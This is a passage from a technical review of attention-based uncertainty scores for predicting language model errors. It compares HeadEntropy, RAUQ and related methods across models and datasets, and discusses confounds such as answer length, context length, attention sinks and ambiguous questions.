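| Output entropy | 0.609 | 0.657 | 0.684 | 0.578 | 0.700 | 0.646 |
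| Lookback ratio | 0.719 | 0.596 | 0.596 | 0.645 | 0.376 | 0.586 |

On average, HeadEntropy predicts errors clearly better than guessing and better than the alternatives, but it still ranks about a quarter of the pairs of one right and one wrong answer in the wrong order. On FEVER, the share is more than a third.

The same results look quite different when averaged over datasets and split by model.

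| Score | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HeadEntropy | 0.815 | 0.821 | 0.800 | 0.733 | 0.536 |
| Attention Score | 0.769 | 0.743 | 0.691 | 0.740 | 0.501 |
| Output entropy | 0.580 | 0.628 | 0.576 | 0.706 | 0.723 |

HeadEntropy predicts errors much better than output entropy on the Qwen3 models but much worse on Llama, where it is close to chance, so testing only Llama would have made attention spread look almost useless. Part of the reason for the difference may be that the Qwen3 and Gemma models wrote out their reasoning before answering and Llama did not, but Ostmeier and colleagues leave the question open.

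Llama's attention contains information about its errors. Ostmeier and colleagues trained a classifier on the separate HeadEntropy values of all 1,024 heads, and it reached an AUROC of 0.879 on TriviaQA and 0.858 on HotpotQA. The plain average over heads apparently loses this information, perhaps because opposite changes in different heads cancel out. If so, wider attention does not predict more errors in every head.

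In one experiment, Ostmeier and colleagues tested the theory behind the rule by measuring attention on 1,000 trivia questions at five checkpoints from the training of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model. Between checkpoints, attention narrowed slightly more on the questions where the model's probability for the right answer had risen most. This difference appeared in all four intervals but was tiny, about 0.0035 on a scale from 0 to 1. On questions where the model had got worse, attention changed no differently from the rest. Learning therefore seems to narrow attention a little, which fits the theory, but the experiment tracked changes during training and did not measure how often a finished model is wrong at a given level of attention spread.

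### Whether answer length would do as well

Ostmeier and colleagues compared HeadEntropy with nine other methods, but none of them used reply length alone, and the appendices include no control for length. This omission matters most for MATH, where the attention scores did best.

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) used output length alone to separate right from wrong answers on MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from the same source. The AUROC ranged from 0.838 to 0.929 across eight models, a range that includes HeadEntropy's 0.879 and the Attention Score's 0.882. *U-Space* (2026) also found that wrong reasoning traces were longer, with a median length between 1.33 and 4.79 times that of right ones on four benchmarks. The studies used different models and problems, so this doesn't prove that attention scores on MATH merely reflect length. But counting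 tokens could give a similar AUROC, so the MATH result is weak evidence for attention until someone compares the two methods on the same answers.

How Ostmeier and colleagues handled long replies may add to the problem. They limited replies to 768 tokens and removed truncated ones only from the training data. A reply cut off before it reaches an answer is marked wrong, and any score that changes with length can detect it. On MedMCQA, Qwen3-8B wrote about 505 tokens of reasoning on average and answered 39% of the questions correctly. Llama-3.1-8B got 50% right, although Qwen3-8B had beaten it on trivia by 58% to 45%. Truncated replies would explain that reversal, though there may be other causes. They would also make the high AUROC on MedMCQA less impressive.

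For short answers, a direct comparison favours attention over simple properties of the text. Van Dijk tested several such properties on TriviaQA with Llama-3.2-3B. Treating longer answers as more likely to be wrong gave an AUROC of 0.64, and doing the same with longer prompts gave 0.56. The classifier trained on attention divergence reached 0.858. Length may explain part of that score, but it cannot explain all of it.

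### What attention adds to output probabilities

An attention score can predict errors well and still be redundant if output probabilities already contain the same information. RAUQ can help test this because it is equivalent to perplexity when the weight on attention is zero.

Vazhentsev and colleagues tested RAUQ on twelve datasets: seven for question answering, three for summarisation and two for translation. They measured answer quality by accuracy on multiple-choice and mathematics questions, by COMET (a trained metric of translation quality) on translations, and by AlignScore, a model that estimates whether two texts agree, on the remaining tasks. Their main metric, PRR, measures how well uncertainty scores rank answers by quality. The table shows the mean PRR over the twelve datasets for the four main models, none of which had been trained to follow instructions.

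| Score | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen-2.5 7B | Gemma-2 9B | Falcon-3 10B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAUQ | 0.413 | 0.335 | 0.422 | 0.351 |
| Perplexity | 0.370 | 0.331 | 0.385 | 0.326 |
| Sequence probability | 0.342 | 0.291 | 0.357 | 0.301 |
| Attention Score | 0.069 | 0.078 | 0.087 | 0.094 |

RAUQ has the highest mean on all four models. It leads perplexity by between 0.004 and 0.043, and its overall AUROC is 0.716, compared with 0.710 for perplexity.

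On Llama, RAUQ's attention weight and recurrence together add 0.043 to PRR compared with perplexity, the score a user would otherwise choose. Removing the attention weight in the ablation described earlier lowered PRR by 0.083, but part of that loss comes from damaging the formula. Without the weight, the formula carries each token's confidence forward at full strength, which is apparently harmful by itself, and the resulting PRR of 0.330 is worse than perplexity's. Attention also doesn't help in every formula. Simply multiplying each token's probability by the attention weight gave a PRR of 0.322.

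About half of the 0.043 gain comes from SciQ, a set of science questions, where perplexity gets a PRR of 0.244 and RAUQ gets 0.506. The mean gain over the other eleven datasets is 0.023. Perplexity is unusually poor on SciQ, and plain sequence probability gets 0.459 there without using attention. Choosing the better of those two output scores for each dataset would give a mean of 0.406 on Llama, almost the same as RAUQ. Choosing in advance would require some labelled answers or a good guess about the task, so RAUQ's practical advantage is that one formula does reasonably well on every dataset.

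The clearest gain is in translation, where RAUQ beats both perplexity and sequence probability in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. On German to English with Llama, for example, RAUQ gets 0.509, while the better of the other two methods gets 0.459.

These differences are about as large as some unexplained variation within the paper. The default version of RAUQ on Llama-3.1 8B has a mean PRR of 0.413 in the main results, 0.395 in a test of head selection and 0.388 in a comparison of confidence signals. Most of the variation comes from summaries of CNN news articles, where the PRR is 0.452 in the main results and below 0.2 in the other two. The same dataset makes it hard to tell whether RAUQ works because attention drops at wrong tokens, the pattern that inspired it. When Vazhentsev and colleagues subtracted a head's recent average from its attention weight, mean PRR fell from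 0.413 to 0.366, and they concluded that the absolute weight is the better signal. But the modified version scored only 0.096 on the CNN summaries, and without them the gap between the two versions shrinks from 0.047 to about 0.02.

Another experiment suggests that attention weights may not be essential. Vazhentsev and colleagues replaced them with scores from integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each part of a network contributed to an output. Mean PRR across seven datasets fell only from 0.444 to 0.440. They present this as evidence that the method could extend to models without ordinary attention. Another possible explanation is that the recurrence works with many kinds of weight below 1, because any such weight stops old confidence from accumulating. Replacing the attention weight with a constant would distinguish these explanations, but the paper's ablations don't include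 that test.

The Attention Score, which doesn't use output probabilities, predicts errors only weakly on average. Even the improved version described earlier, with one chosen head per layer and no prompt tokens, has a mean PRR of only 0.144 on Llama. RAUQ's 0.413 comes mostly from the output layer, since perplexity gets 0.370 without using attention. The improved Attention Score also varies widely across datasets. It gets 0.414 on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, not far below perplexity's 0.492, but is slightly worse than random on TruthfulQA.

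Attention alone sometimes predicts errors best. For example, in tests with instruction-tuned models, the original Attention Score had the highest PRR of all methods on summaries, 0.321 with GPT-OSS 20B and 0.230 with Llama-3.1 8B-Instruct. Sequence probability scored 0.220 and 0.184. RAUQ, which combines attention with token probabilities, scored lower still, at 0.196 and 0.150. A long summary can be worded in many acceptable ways, so token probabilities may reflect word choice more than factual accuracy, which would make attention more useful.

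The HeadEntropy results address redundancy less directly. On the Qwen3 models, attention spread ranked errors much better than output entropy, so it must have contained information that output entropy missed. A model that has just written out its reasoning may be nearly certain of the answer tokens whether or not the reasoning was sound, in which case output entropy would be low for both right and wrong answers. But Ostmeier and colleagues didn't test the scores in combination, so it is unknown how much attention spread adds to output entropy.

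Vazhentsev and colleagues also checked some answers by hand, which gives a rough view of actual error rates. Nineteen of the twenty TruthfulQA answers with the highest RAUQ scores were wrong, as were ten of the twenty with the lowest scores. On these questions, a high score was a reliable warning of an error, but an answer was not safe to use just because its score was low.

### Why the Attention Score looks weak in one study and respectable in another

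The Attention Score has a mean AUROC of 0.685 in the HeadEntropy study and 0.538 in the RAUQ study. These results appear to conflict, since the second is close to chance.

The two studies mostly agree on the model family they both used. Ostmeier and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.501 with the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, and Vazhentsev and colleagues found 0.497 for question answering with the base version. Both results are about chance level. The higher average in the HeadEntropy study comes from the Qwen3 and Gemma models, which wrote out long reasoning, whereas Vazhentsev and colleagues limited answers to 20 tokens on most of their question sets. Van Dijk quotes a figure of 0.48 for the Attention Score on HotpotQA with Mistral-7B, another model that answers directly.

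The results also depend on which datasets are included. Without MATH, the Attention Score's average in the HeadEntropy study falls from 0.685 to 0.636, about the same as output entropy's 0.632. HeadEntropy's average falls to 0.700 but remains the highest.

Researchers disagree about which direction of the score signals an error, but a reversed sign does not explain the weak results. Reversing the score would turn an AUROC of 0.538 into 0.462, which is no more useful. Reversal would help on a few datasets, such as the medical question set MedQUAD. The Attention Score had a PRR of −0.295 there with Llama, so worse answers systematically received safer scores.

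Other differences between the studies could have contributed, including the layer, the prompts and the correctness labels. Such details can greatly change the results for even a familiar output score. *Spectral Geometry of Attention* (2026) reports a PRR of 0.11 for perplexity on TriviaQA with LLaMA-3.1-8B, whereas Vazhentsev and colleagues found 0.51 for nominally the same score, dataset and model. Comparisons between methods are therefore much more reliable within a study than across studies.

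### What training on labelled answers gains

In the HeadEntropy study, training a classifier on labelled answers raised the mean AUROC by about 0.14, to 0.867, when the test questions came from the same dataset as the training questions. When Ostmeier and colleagues tested the classifier on a different dataset, its AUROC was 0.74. The untrained average does equally well, so the gain from training on labels did not carry over to the new dataset.

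Classifiers trained on other internal signals lost more. One that used hidden states, the vectors that pass between layers, fell from 0.87 to 0.62, and one that used the lookback ratio fell from 0.82 to 0.65. The paper's abstract describes untrained HeadEntropy as matching a hidden-state classifier on new domains, and the main text gives that classifier an AUROC of 0.739. But the appendix gives it 0.62 and attributes 0.74 to HeadEntropy's own transferred classifier. If the appendix is right, untrained HeadEntropy does considerably better than the hidden-state classifier on new domains.

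Vazhentsev and colleagues observed the same kind of loss on ten datasets with Llama-3.1 8B. The table shows mean PRR for two attention-based classifiers and for RAUQ, which requires no training. TAD learns from attention and token probabilities how each token depends on earlier ones.

| Method | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on the other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| TAD | 0.538 | 0.220 |
| Lookback ratio classifier | 0.495 | 0.166 |
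| RAUQ (untrained) | 0.432 | 0.432 |

Users should probably train a classifier if they can label answers from their own task, and use an untrained score otherwise. But a trained classifier can fail even on new answers from the same dataset. Ostmeier and colleagues trained HeadEntropy classifiers on answers that the model generated with almost no randomness, then tested them on answers sampled with more. AUROC barely fell on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, but on MedMCQA it dropped from 0.94 to 0.70 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.74 to 0.54 for Llama. They attribute the drop to unreliable answers, since the models' own accuracy had fallen to 12% and 18%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. However, a working error detector would have been especially valuable here because most answers were wrong.

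### Attention over images

A common error in models that take images as well as text is to describe an object that isn't in the image. Song, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked in *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* whether attention is more spread out over the image when a model names such an object.

Ordinary attention entropy is flawed here because it can be high even when the model attends only to the right object. The model receives an image as a grid of patches, each represented by a token, so attention spread evenly over a dog that fills half of the picture covers many tokens and has a high entropy. Song and colleagues therefore used a separate network to label every patch with the kind of thing it shows. They added up the attention weights within each category and calculated the entropy over categories, divided by its maximum. Attention that stays on the dog then has an entropy of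 zero, however large the dog is.

For detecting errors, they combined this entropy with the total attention $M$ that the object's word pays to the image:

$$R = M\,(1 - \text{entropy})$$

A high value of $R$ means that the model attends strongly to the image and concentrates that attention on few kinds of things. $R$ was averaged over the heads in the middle layers and tested on descriptions of 1,000 photographs, with each named object marked as real or invented according to the dataset's annotations. The AUROC was 0.766 for the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 and 0.757 for the 13-billion-parameter version. The best competing method, which also uses visual attention, scored 0.749 and 0.747.

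This is a ranking result, and the gains of 0.017 and 0.010 are small. They can't be attributed to entropy alone, because a model that invents an object may be attending little to the image, which the factor $M$ captures, and the study doesn't report an AUROC for entropy without $M$. The study does show that attention over images predicts errors about as well as HeadEntropy does for text.

### Attention entropy during generation

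*Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models* (Adeseye, Adeseye and colleagues, 2026) recorded attention entropy at every step while four models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters answered the TruthfulQA questions. Two researchers independently judged the replies and agreed on 88% of them, which is a more careful way to label correctness than the automatic methods used in most studies. However, the analysis compares averages for whole models and doesn't test whether attention entropy was higher for wrong answers, so it measures neither ranking nor calibration.

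The averages offer little support for a simple rule linking attention entropy to errors. Gemma-3-1B had the highest attention entropy, 2.40 nats, and also the highest share of hallucinated content among its incorrect answers. But Llama-3.2-1B had the lowest entropy, 1.81 nats, while a small DeepSeek model, at 1.90 nats, had the most accurate best answers. With only four models, which also differ in architecture and training, any pattern could be a coincidence.

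The study's most consistent finding is that attention entropy rose between the first and last fifth of the reply in all four models, by 0.28 to 0.72 nats. Output entropy rose in two models and fell in the other two, which is further evidence that the two entropies measure different things. The rise in attention entropy may not reflect growing uncertainty, because the number of visible tokens also grows during a reply, and this raises the maximum possible entropy. That maximum is the logarithm of the number of visible tokens, which can be approximated from the models' average prompt and reply lengths. As a fraction of this maximum, attention entropy changed by only −0.06 to +0.03, and it fell in two models.

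### The few measurements of calibration

*Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) presents UQAC, a method for models that reason at length before answering, and reports both AUROC and ECE. The probability of the final answer given one particular line of reasoning is often close to 1 and is a weak indicator of whether the reasoning was right. It would be better to average the answer's probability over all possible lines of reasoning, but there are far too many.

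UQAC uses attention to reduce that number. It starts from the answer and finds the earlier tokens that received the most attention, then the tokens those attended to, and so on back to the question. In a mathematics problem, this chain might contain the intermediate results and skip the connecting words. UQAC then considers alternatives only for the tokens in the chain and estimates the answer's probability from those.

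The paper reports decent AUROC and significantly lower ECE than the methods it compares with. A variant that chose tokens by similarity, without following attention backwards, did notably worse on both metrics, so attention contributes to the result. But the paper measures the calibration of an output probability. It uses attention to select the tokens that enter the calculation, much as Kumar and Sarawagi used attention entropy to select the temperature. The low ECE therefore doesn't show that the spread of attention corresponds to an error rate.

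*Spectral Geometry of Attention* proposes another attention-based score and reports the ECE of several scores that need only one answer from the model. Its authors include these figures for completeness and say they don't expect the scores to be calibrated, since they care about PRR, which measures only ranking.

Van Dijk provides the most direct evidence, using a classifier that estimates the probability that an answer is correct from attention divergence, without output probabilities. Van Dijk tested three instruction-trained models, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Mistral-7B, on four datasets, labelled answers by matching text, option letters or final numbers, and calculated ECE with ten bins on answers held out from training.

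Small test sets inflate ECE because the error rate in each bin is partly noise. The last column of the table estimates the ECE that a perfectly calibrated classifier would get from noise alone, assuming its probabilities were spread evenly over the ten bins.

| Dataset | Answers per test | AUROC across models | ECE across models | Expected from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | about 54 | 0.891–0.906 | 0.201–0.224 | 0.13 |
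| TriviaQA | 400 | 0.835–0.846 | 0.059–0.064 | 0.05 |
| HotpotQA | 400 | 0.778–0.804 | 0.064–0.096 | 0.05 |
| GSM8K | about 264 | 0.767–0.945 | 0.044–0.060 | 0.06 |

On TriviaQA and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the measured ECE is about what a perfectly calibrated classifier would get, and on HotpotQA it is somewhat higher. The classifier ranks answers better on TruthfulQA than on the other two factual datasets, but its calibration there is the worst of all four. Some of that miscalibration is noise. The classifier also had only about 218 answers to learn from and one input for every attention head, or 1,024 inputs for Mistral-7B. A classifier with so many inputs and so few examples tends to become overconfident.

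The TriviaQA results for Llama and Mistral are identical to three decimal places in AUROC, accuracy and ECE, including their standard deviations. Two different models are very unlikely to match this closely, so one row may be a copying error, and the TriviaQA result may rest on only two models.

These figures are the best available sign that attention can yield accurate probabilities of error, but they apply to a classifier fitted on labelled answers and tested on more questions from the same dataset. Van Dijk did not test the classifier on another dataset and lists this as future work. HeadEntropy's classifier is built in nearly the same way, and its AUROC fell by 0.13 when it was applied to new datasets. Nobody has reported how accurate its probabilities were on those datasets.

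## Why uncertainty can be high without an error, and low with one

Van Dijk's classifier gave fairly accurate probabilities of error on questions like those it was trained on. Whether it would be as accurate on other questions depends on why attention is related to errors. Ostmeier and colleagues offer the most developed explanation, and deriving a calibrated score from it requires four premises.

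1. The more widely a head spreads its attention, the more easily further training would change its attention pattern.
2. An answer that relies on easily changed patterns has little support in the training data.
3. Answers with little support in the training data are wrong more often.
4. The relation between attention and errors is the same for short and long texts, for different heads and for different tasks.

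If the last premise were false, a score could still rank errors within one dataset. But the same score would correspond to different error rates in different settings, so no single calibration map could be right in all of them.

### How attention spread relates to further training

The link between spread and training starts from a mathematical identity. The Jacobian of the softmax is a table of rates of change. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which the attention weight $a_i$ changes when the raw score $s_j$ changes. Differentiating the softmax formula gives

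$$J_{ii} = a_i(1-a_i), \qquad J_{ij} = -a_i a_j \quad \text{for } i \neq j$$

Raising one token's raw score raises its own weight and lowers the others. Raising all the raw scores equally changes nothing, so every row of the table sums to zero. The sum of the diagonal entries is called the trace:

$$\text{tr}(J) = \sum_i a_i(1-a_i) = 1 - \sum_i a_i^2 = 1 - e^{-H_2}$$

The trace is therefore exactly the HeadEntropy of one row of weights, where $H_2$ is the Rényi entropy of order 2.

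The identity is exact, but it covers only part of what determines a training update. If $g_i$ is the rate at which the training loss changes with the weight $a_i$, then the loss changes with the raw scores at the rate $Jg$, so an update depends on $g$ as well as on the Jacobian $J$. Ostmeier and colleagues acknowledge that they don't measure the gradient reaching each head, and they present the identity as a motivation for their score.

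The missing factor can matter a great deal. Suppose a head spreads its weight evenly over four equally useful tokens, so $g$ has the same value for all of them. Each row of $J$ sums to zero, so $Jg$ is zero and training would not change the head's attention, even though its trace is the highest possible with four tokens. Now suppose a head puts all its weight on the wrong token. Its trace is zero, so $Jg$ is again zero, however bad the mistake. This pattern is stable only because the softmax is saturated, which can happen whether or not the head found the right token.

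The result also depends on using the trace. Ostmeier and colleagues note that there is no single definition of a "large" Jacobian. Another common measure is the largest eigenvalue, which here is the most the weights can move per unit of change in the raw scores, for very small changes. For equal weights on $n$ tokens, the trace is $1 - 1/n$ but the largest eigenvalue is $1/n$. Going from 4 tokens to 400 raises the trace from 0.75 to 0.9975 and lowers the largest eigenvalue from 0.25 to 0.0025. By the second measure, very wide attention is among the hardest to change.

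The checkpoint experiment on OLMo-2-1B provides more direct evidence that learning narrows attention. Ostmeier and colleagues found that attention narrowed by an extra 0.0035 on the questions where the model had improved most. This effect was very consistent, with a p-value of about 2 in a trillion, but small. The rows (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) differ by 0.27, about 77 times as much.

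Results from a different kind of training partly support this. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and compared the gradients from different tokens in its replies. The tokens whose attention was spread most widely produced large gradients, which fits the idea that training still had much to change there. But these gradients covered the whole network, so the changes may not have been in the attention patterns. The gradients' direction was also unstable, and in five of eight runs that trained only on these tokens, the model's replies degenerated.

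### Wide attention when an answer needs it

Some answers need information from many places in the text, so a model may have to spread its attention to get them right, as when it summarises a page or adds up a column of figures. *When Context Misleads* (Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) notes that diffuse attention in its own measurements need not mean confusion and may be necessary for gathering context.

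Researchers gave Dutch language models short stories, such as one in which Megan eats a pear, does not eat an apple, and the next morning "again" eats an apple. That story is incoherent because she had not eaten an apple before. The researchers measured each head's attention entropy at the word "again" and looked for heads whose entropy depended on whether the story had mentioned an apple. In a medium-sized Dutch model, they then switched off the 25 heads with the largest differences. This changed how predictable the word "apple" was in three of the four types of story, including both coherent types. The heads whose attention entropy varied most were therefore helping the model keep track of the story.

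Li and colleagues found something similar in mathematical reasoning. Five of their eight training runs on wide-attention tokens failed. The other three averaged 12.3% on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, compared with 5.8% for ordinary training on all tokens. The failures count against the method, but the higher scores would be surprising if wide attention mostly marked places where the model had gone wrong. Li and colleagues suggest that a predictable step in an argument can draw on evidence from many positions, while an uncertain step may depend on only a few.

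This would also explain the weak negative correlation of −0.19 that they measured between attention entropy and output entropy in Qwen3. In their training experiments, using only the fifth of tokens with the highest output entropy gave an average score of 34.4 over four mathematics benchmarks, the same as using all tokens. Using only the fifth with the highest attention entropy averaged 22.1, because of the failed runs. If the two entropies picked out largely the same tokens, the results should have been much closer.

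Narrow attention is equally hard to interpret on its own. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) cautions that low attention entropy does not mean the attended positions are relevant.

### Context length

The maximum attention entropy grows with the number of visible tokens, so irrelevant extra text can raise the uncertainty score without changing the answer. Length is therefore a nuisance factor, meaning something other than error that affects the score.

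Dividing the entropy by $\log n$, where $n$ is the number of visible tokens, only partly corrects for this. The table shows the effect at 100 and 1,000 tokens for three heads that each follow a fixed rule.

| What the head does | Entropy, 100 tokens | Entropy, 1,000 tokens | Normalised, 100 tokens | Normalised, 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight on all tokens | 4.61 | 6.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
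| Equal weight on ten tokens | 2.30 | 2.30 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 on the first token, the rest evenly spread | 0.78 | 1.02 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

Normalising removes the effect of length for the head that spreads its weight over everything. For the head that always uses ten tokens, it creates a length effect where there was none. For the last head, it turns a small rise into a small fall. A model contains heads of many kinds, so dividing by $\log n$ removes the growth of the maximum but doesn't guarantee that the result is independent of length. Context length explains part of the rise in attention entropy that Adeseye and colleagues measured during replies, but the normalised figures can't be used to determine exactly how much.

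Li and colleagues also restricted the calculation to the first 256 visible positions, or to the positions with the largest weights. Tokens with concentrated attention remained distinct from tokens with diffuse attention under each definition. The distance over which tokens attended varied more with the definition. A conclusion about attention that holds under only one of these definitions may be a product of the formula.

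Text length does sometimes affect attention and accuracy together. In *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2024) trained two versions of a 1.1-billion-parameter model on texts of 2,048 tokens, one with a standard method of marking each token's position and one with no position markers. On longer texts, the models' average attention entropy rose sharply at about the same length as their perplexity did. A model may therefore spread its attention widely because it is failing on texts longer than those it was trained on.

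Wang and colleagues then made attention narrower by multiplying all the raw scores by 1.2. This let the model without position markers handle texts of 4,000 tokens, but it didn't help the other model. They also fitted a separate multiplier for each of the 704 heads. This made attention wider on average than the shared multiplier did, but the predictions were better, with log perplexity lower by 0.2 at 4,000 tokens and 0.8 at 8,000. The shared multiplier had apparently harmed some heads that work better with wide attention. The narrowest attention therefore did not give the best predictions, even in a setting where wide attention accompanied failure.

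Length can also appear to have the opposite effect. Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, argue that longer sequences make attention more concentrated, partly because common position markers favour nearby tokens. They measure concentration by the share of attention weights below a fixed threshold, which can rise with length even when attention is perfectly even. For example, equal weights over 50 tokens are 0.02 each, so all of them are above a threshold of 0.01. Over 1,000 tokens they are 0.001 each, so the same threshold would classify the attention as completely sparse even though its entropy is much higher.

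### Attention sinks and differences between heads

The softmax makes a head's weights sum to one, even when no token is useful to it. In that case, many heads put most of their weight on the first token, which is often a marker with no meaning of its own. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin, 2026) reports an earlier finding by Qiu and colleagues that a 15-billion-parameter model sent 46.7% of its attention to the first token on average, and 83% in one layer.

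Sinks can make a head with nothing to contribute look very confident. Suppose a head puts 0.99 of its weight on the first token and spreads the remaining 0.01 evenly over 399 others. Its entropy is 0.12 nats. Leaving out the first token and rescaling the other weights to sum to one raises the entropy to 5.99 nats, the maximum for 399 tokens. Van Dijk attributed diffuse attention to a model having no particular token to focus on when it lacks relevant knowledge. In a head with a sink, the same situation would produce low entropy.

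Excluding the sink makes this head's score depend entirely on how the head distributes the remaining 1% of its weight, which may have almost no effect on the answer. The resulting score may be mostly noise, but the sink dominates the score if it is included.

The size of the sink varies between models. Qiu and colleagues reduced the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8% by adding a gate, a small component that lets a head output almost nothing. Rizwan and colleagues could not reproduce this effect in models of about one million parameters, but they removed nearly all of the sink by changing only the training objective. The same attention entropy can therefore mean different things in two models with the same number of heads and layers, and there is no reason to expect a calibration map fitted to one to work on the other.

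Attention entropy also differs between heads in the same model. *From Rigid to Dynamic* (2026) found that the entropy of some heads stayed below a tiny value, such as 0.00001, for every token, while the entropy of others changed from token to token. Wang and colleagues found heads whose entropy settled near 1 and others near 10. A head with constant entropy adds the same amount to every answer's average, so it doesn't affect the ranking, but it does change where any threshold should be set. The heads whose entropy varies most have the largest effect on the ranking, whether or not that variation is related to errors.

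These differences may partly explain why the plain average in HeadEntropy did poorly on Llama-3.1-8B. A classifier with a separate weight for each head can adjust for the differences, but it learns the adjustments from one model and dataset, so they may not fit if the heads behave differently on a new task.

### High output entropy with and without errors

Output entropy avoids the problems with attention sinks and context length because it comes from the distribution over possible next tokens. But a distribution over answers can be flat even when the model has made no error.

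Suppose someone asks a model to name a prime number below 20. There are eight right answers: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19. A model that gives each of them a probability of 1/8 has an output entropy of $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits and is never wrong. A model that always says 7 has an entropy of zero and is also never wrong. Their entropies differ only because they spread probability differently over the correct answers.

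Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, studied a task where high entropy does come with errors. Each sequence uses a secret code that matches 20 symbols one-to-one with 20 outputs. At every step, the model sees a new symbol and predicts its output, and then sees the right answer. At the first step all 20 outputs are equally likely, so the best possible predictor has an entropy of $\log_2 20 = 4.32$ bits and is wrong 95% of the time. Each revealed pair removes one option. At step $k$ the entropy of the best predictor is

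$$H(k) = \log_2(20 - k + 1)$$

If $m$ equally likely options remain and only one is right, the error rate is $1 - 1/m$, which equals $1 - 2^{-H}$, where $H$ is the entropy in bits. Entropy therefore determines the error rate exactly in this task.

| Question | Equally likely answers | Output entropy | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step of the code | 20 | 4.32 bits | 95% |
| Step 13 of the code | 8 | 3 bits | 87.5% |
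| Step 19 of the code | 2 | 1 bit | 50% |
| Name a prime below 20 | 8 | 3 bits | 0% |

A calibration map fitted on the code would give the prime question an 87.5% chance of error. A map fitted on equal numbers of prime questions and step-13 questions would give both a 43.75% chance. It would be calibrated on average but wrong by almost 44 percentage points for each kind of question. Grouping answers by meaning doesn't help, because 2 and 3 are different answers that are both right. The score would have to account for how many answers the question allows.

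The errors in the code task also differ from ordinary mistakes. At the first step, no predictor could be right more than 5% of the time, so all of the risk is Bayes risk and the regret is zero. A high uncertainty score is appropriate there because the prediction will probably be wrong, but it isn't evidence of a flaw in the model's knowledge or reasoning.

### What the wind-tunnel study tested

Agarwal and colleagues call their tasks Bayesian wind tunnels, after the tunnels where engineers test aircraft under controlled conditions. Nobody knows how uncertain a perfect reader should be about the next word of ordinary text, but in the code task Bayes' rule gives the correct probabilities at every step. There are about 2.4 billion billion possible codes, far too many for a model to memorise.

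Agarwal and colleagues trained a small transformer with 2.67 million parameters on this task and tested it on 2,000 new codes. Its output entropy differed from the correct value by 0.003 bits on average, or 0.007 bits in a separate comparison of architectures. A network of similar size without attention was off by 1.85 bits. Two distributions can have the same entropy and still favour different answers, so the researchers also compared the full distributions. On symbols the model had not yet seen in the sequence, it misallocated about 2.7% of the probability.

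A transformer can therefore learn almost perfectly calibrated output probabilities when the task is simple and training examples are plentiful. The study doesn't test whether attention entropy is calibrated, but some of its observations suggest caution about using it. Between two late stages of training, the model's output entropy moved closer to the correct values while its attention patterns barely changed. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that attention selects which information to use and later calculations refine the probabilities. If so, two versions of a model could have nearly the same attention entropy but quite different calibration.

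Attention was also wide in the first layer and narrow in the last, where it concentrated on options that the earlier pairs had not ruled out. The wide attention in the first layer was part of a method that solved the task. Attention in the last layer might narrow as the options run out, which would make its width a useful sign of uncertainty, but the paper doesn't report attention entropy at each step. Removing one head in the first layer damaged the predictions much more than removing any other. A plain average over heads would give that head the same weight as each of the many partly redundant ones.

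### Ambiguous questions

Someone who asks "Who was President Bush's vice president?" could mean George H. W. Bush, whose vice president was Dan Quayle, or George W. Bush, whose vice president was Dick Cheney. A well-informed model might split its probability evenly between the two names, which gives an output entropy of 1 bit. With that same entropy, the model is always right if the grader accepts either name, but wrong half the time if the reference answer is Cheney.

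Attention might not reflect the ambiguity. A head could put nearly all its weight on "Bush" whichever president the user means, just as a head can focus on "coin" when the toss could go either way. Whether attention spreads over more tokens would depend on how the model represents the two readings.

Vazhentsev and colleagues treat detecting ambiguous requests as one purpose of an uncertainty score. For a model that doesn't expose its attention weights, they suggest running a second, open model that could recognise vague or incomplete questions. A high score on the Bush question serves that purpose, but it is a false alarm as a prediction of error whenever the grader accepts both names. This difference between the two goals is consistent with the 2026 finding, described in the introduction to this topic, that information about ambiguity improves error prediction. Neither Vazhentsev and colleagues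 nor Ostmeier and colleagues report separate results for ambiguous questions, so it is unclear how much ambiguity affects RAUQ or HeadEntropy.

Evaluators can label whether each question is ambiguous separately from whether the model's answer is correct. They could then report the error rate at each uncertainty score for clear questions alone, and check whether ambiguity raises the score without raising the error rate.

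### Errors with low uncertainty

A low uncertainty score on a wrong answer is more dangerous than a high score on a correct one, because people may not check the answer. Vazhentsev and colleagues found ten wrong answers among the twenty with the lowest RAUQ scores on TruthfulQA. Seven were factual errors and three were reasoning errors. Most of the ten repeated common misconceptions.

The proposed explanation for RAUQ is that strong attention to the preceding token reflects the model's confidence that the current token follows naturally from it. This may be why misbeliefs are hard for it to detect. A popular false statement appears in many texts, so each of its words follows naturally from the last. The attention weight and token probability that RAUQ uses can then both stay high throughout the false answer.

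Inferring correctness from training support has the same problem. Ostmeier and colleagues suppose that a correct answer rests on associations that training has reinforced, but training also reinforces false associations that occur often enough. If attention narrows as the model learns, it should narrow for a widely repeated myth as well as for a widely repeated fact. At best, the spread of attention would then indicate how familiar an answer is, and familiarity predicts truth only to the extent that the training text is true.

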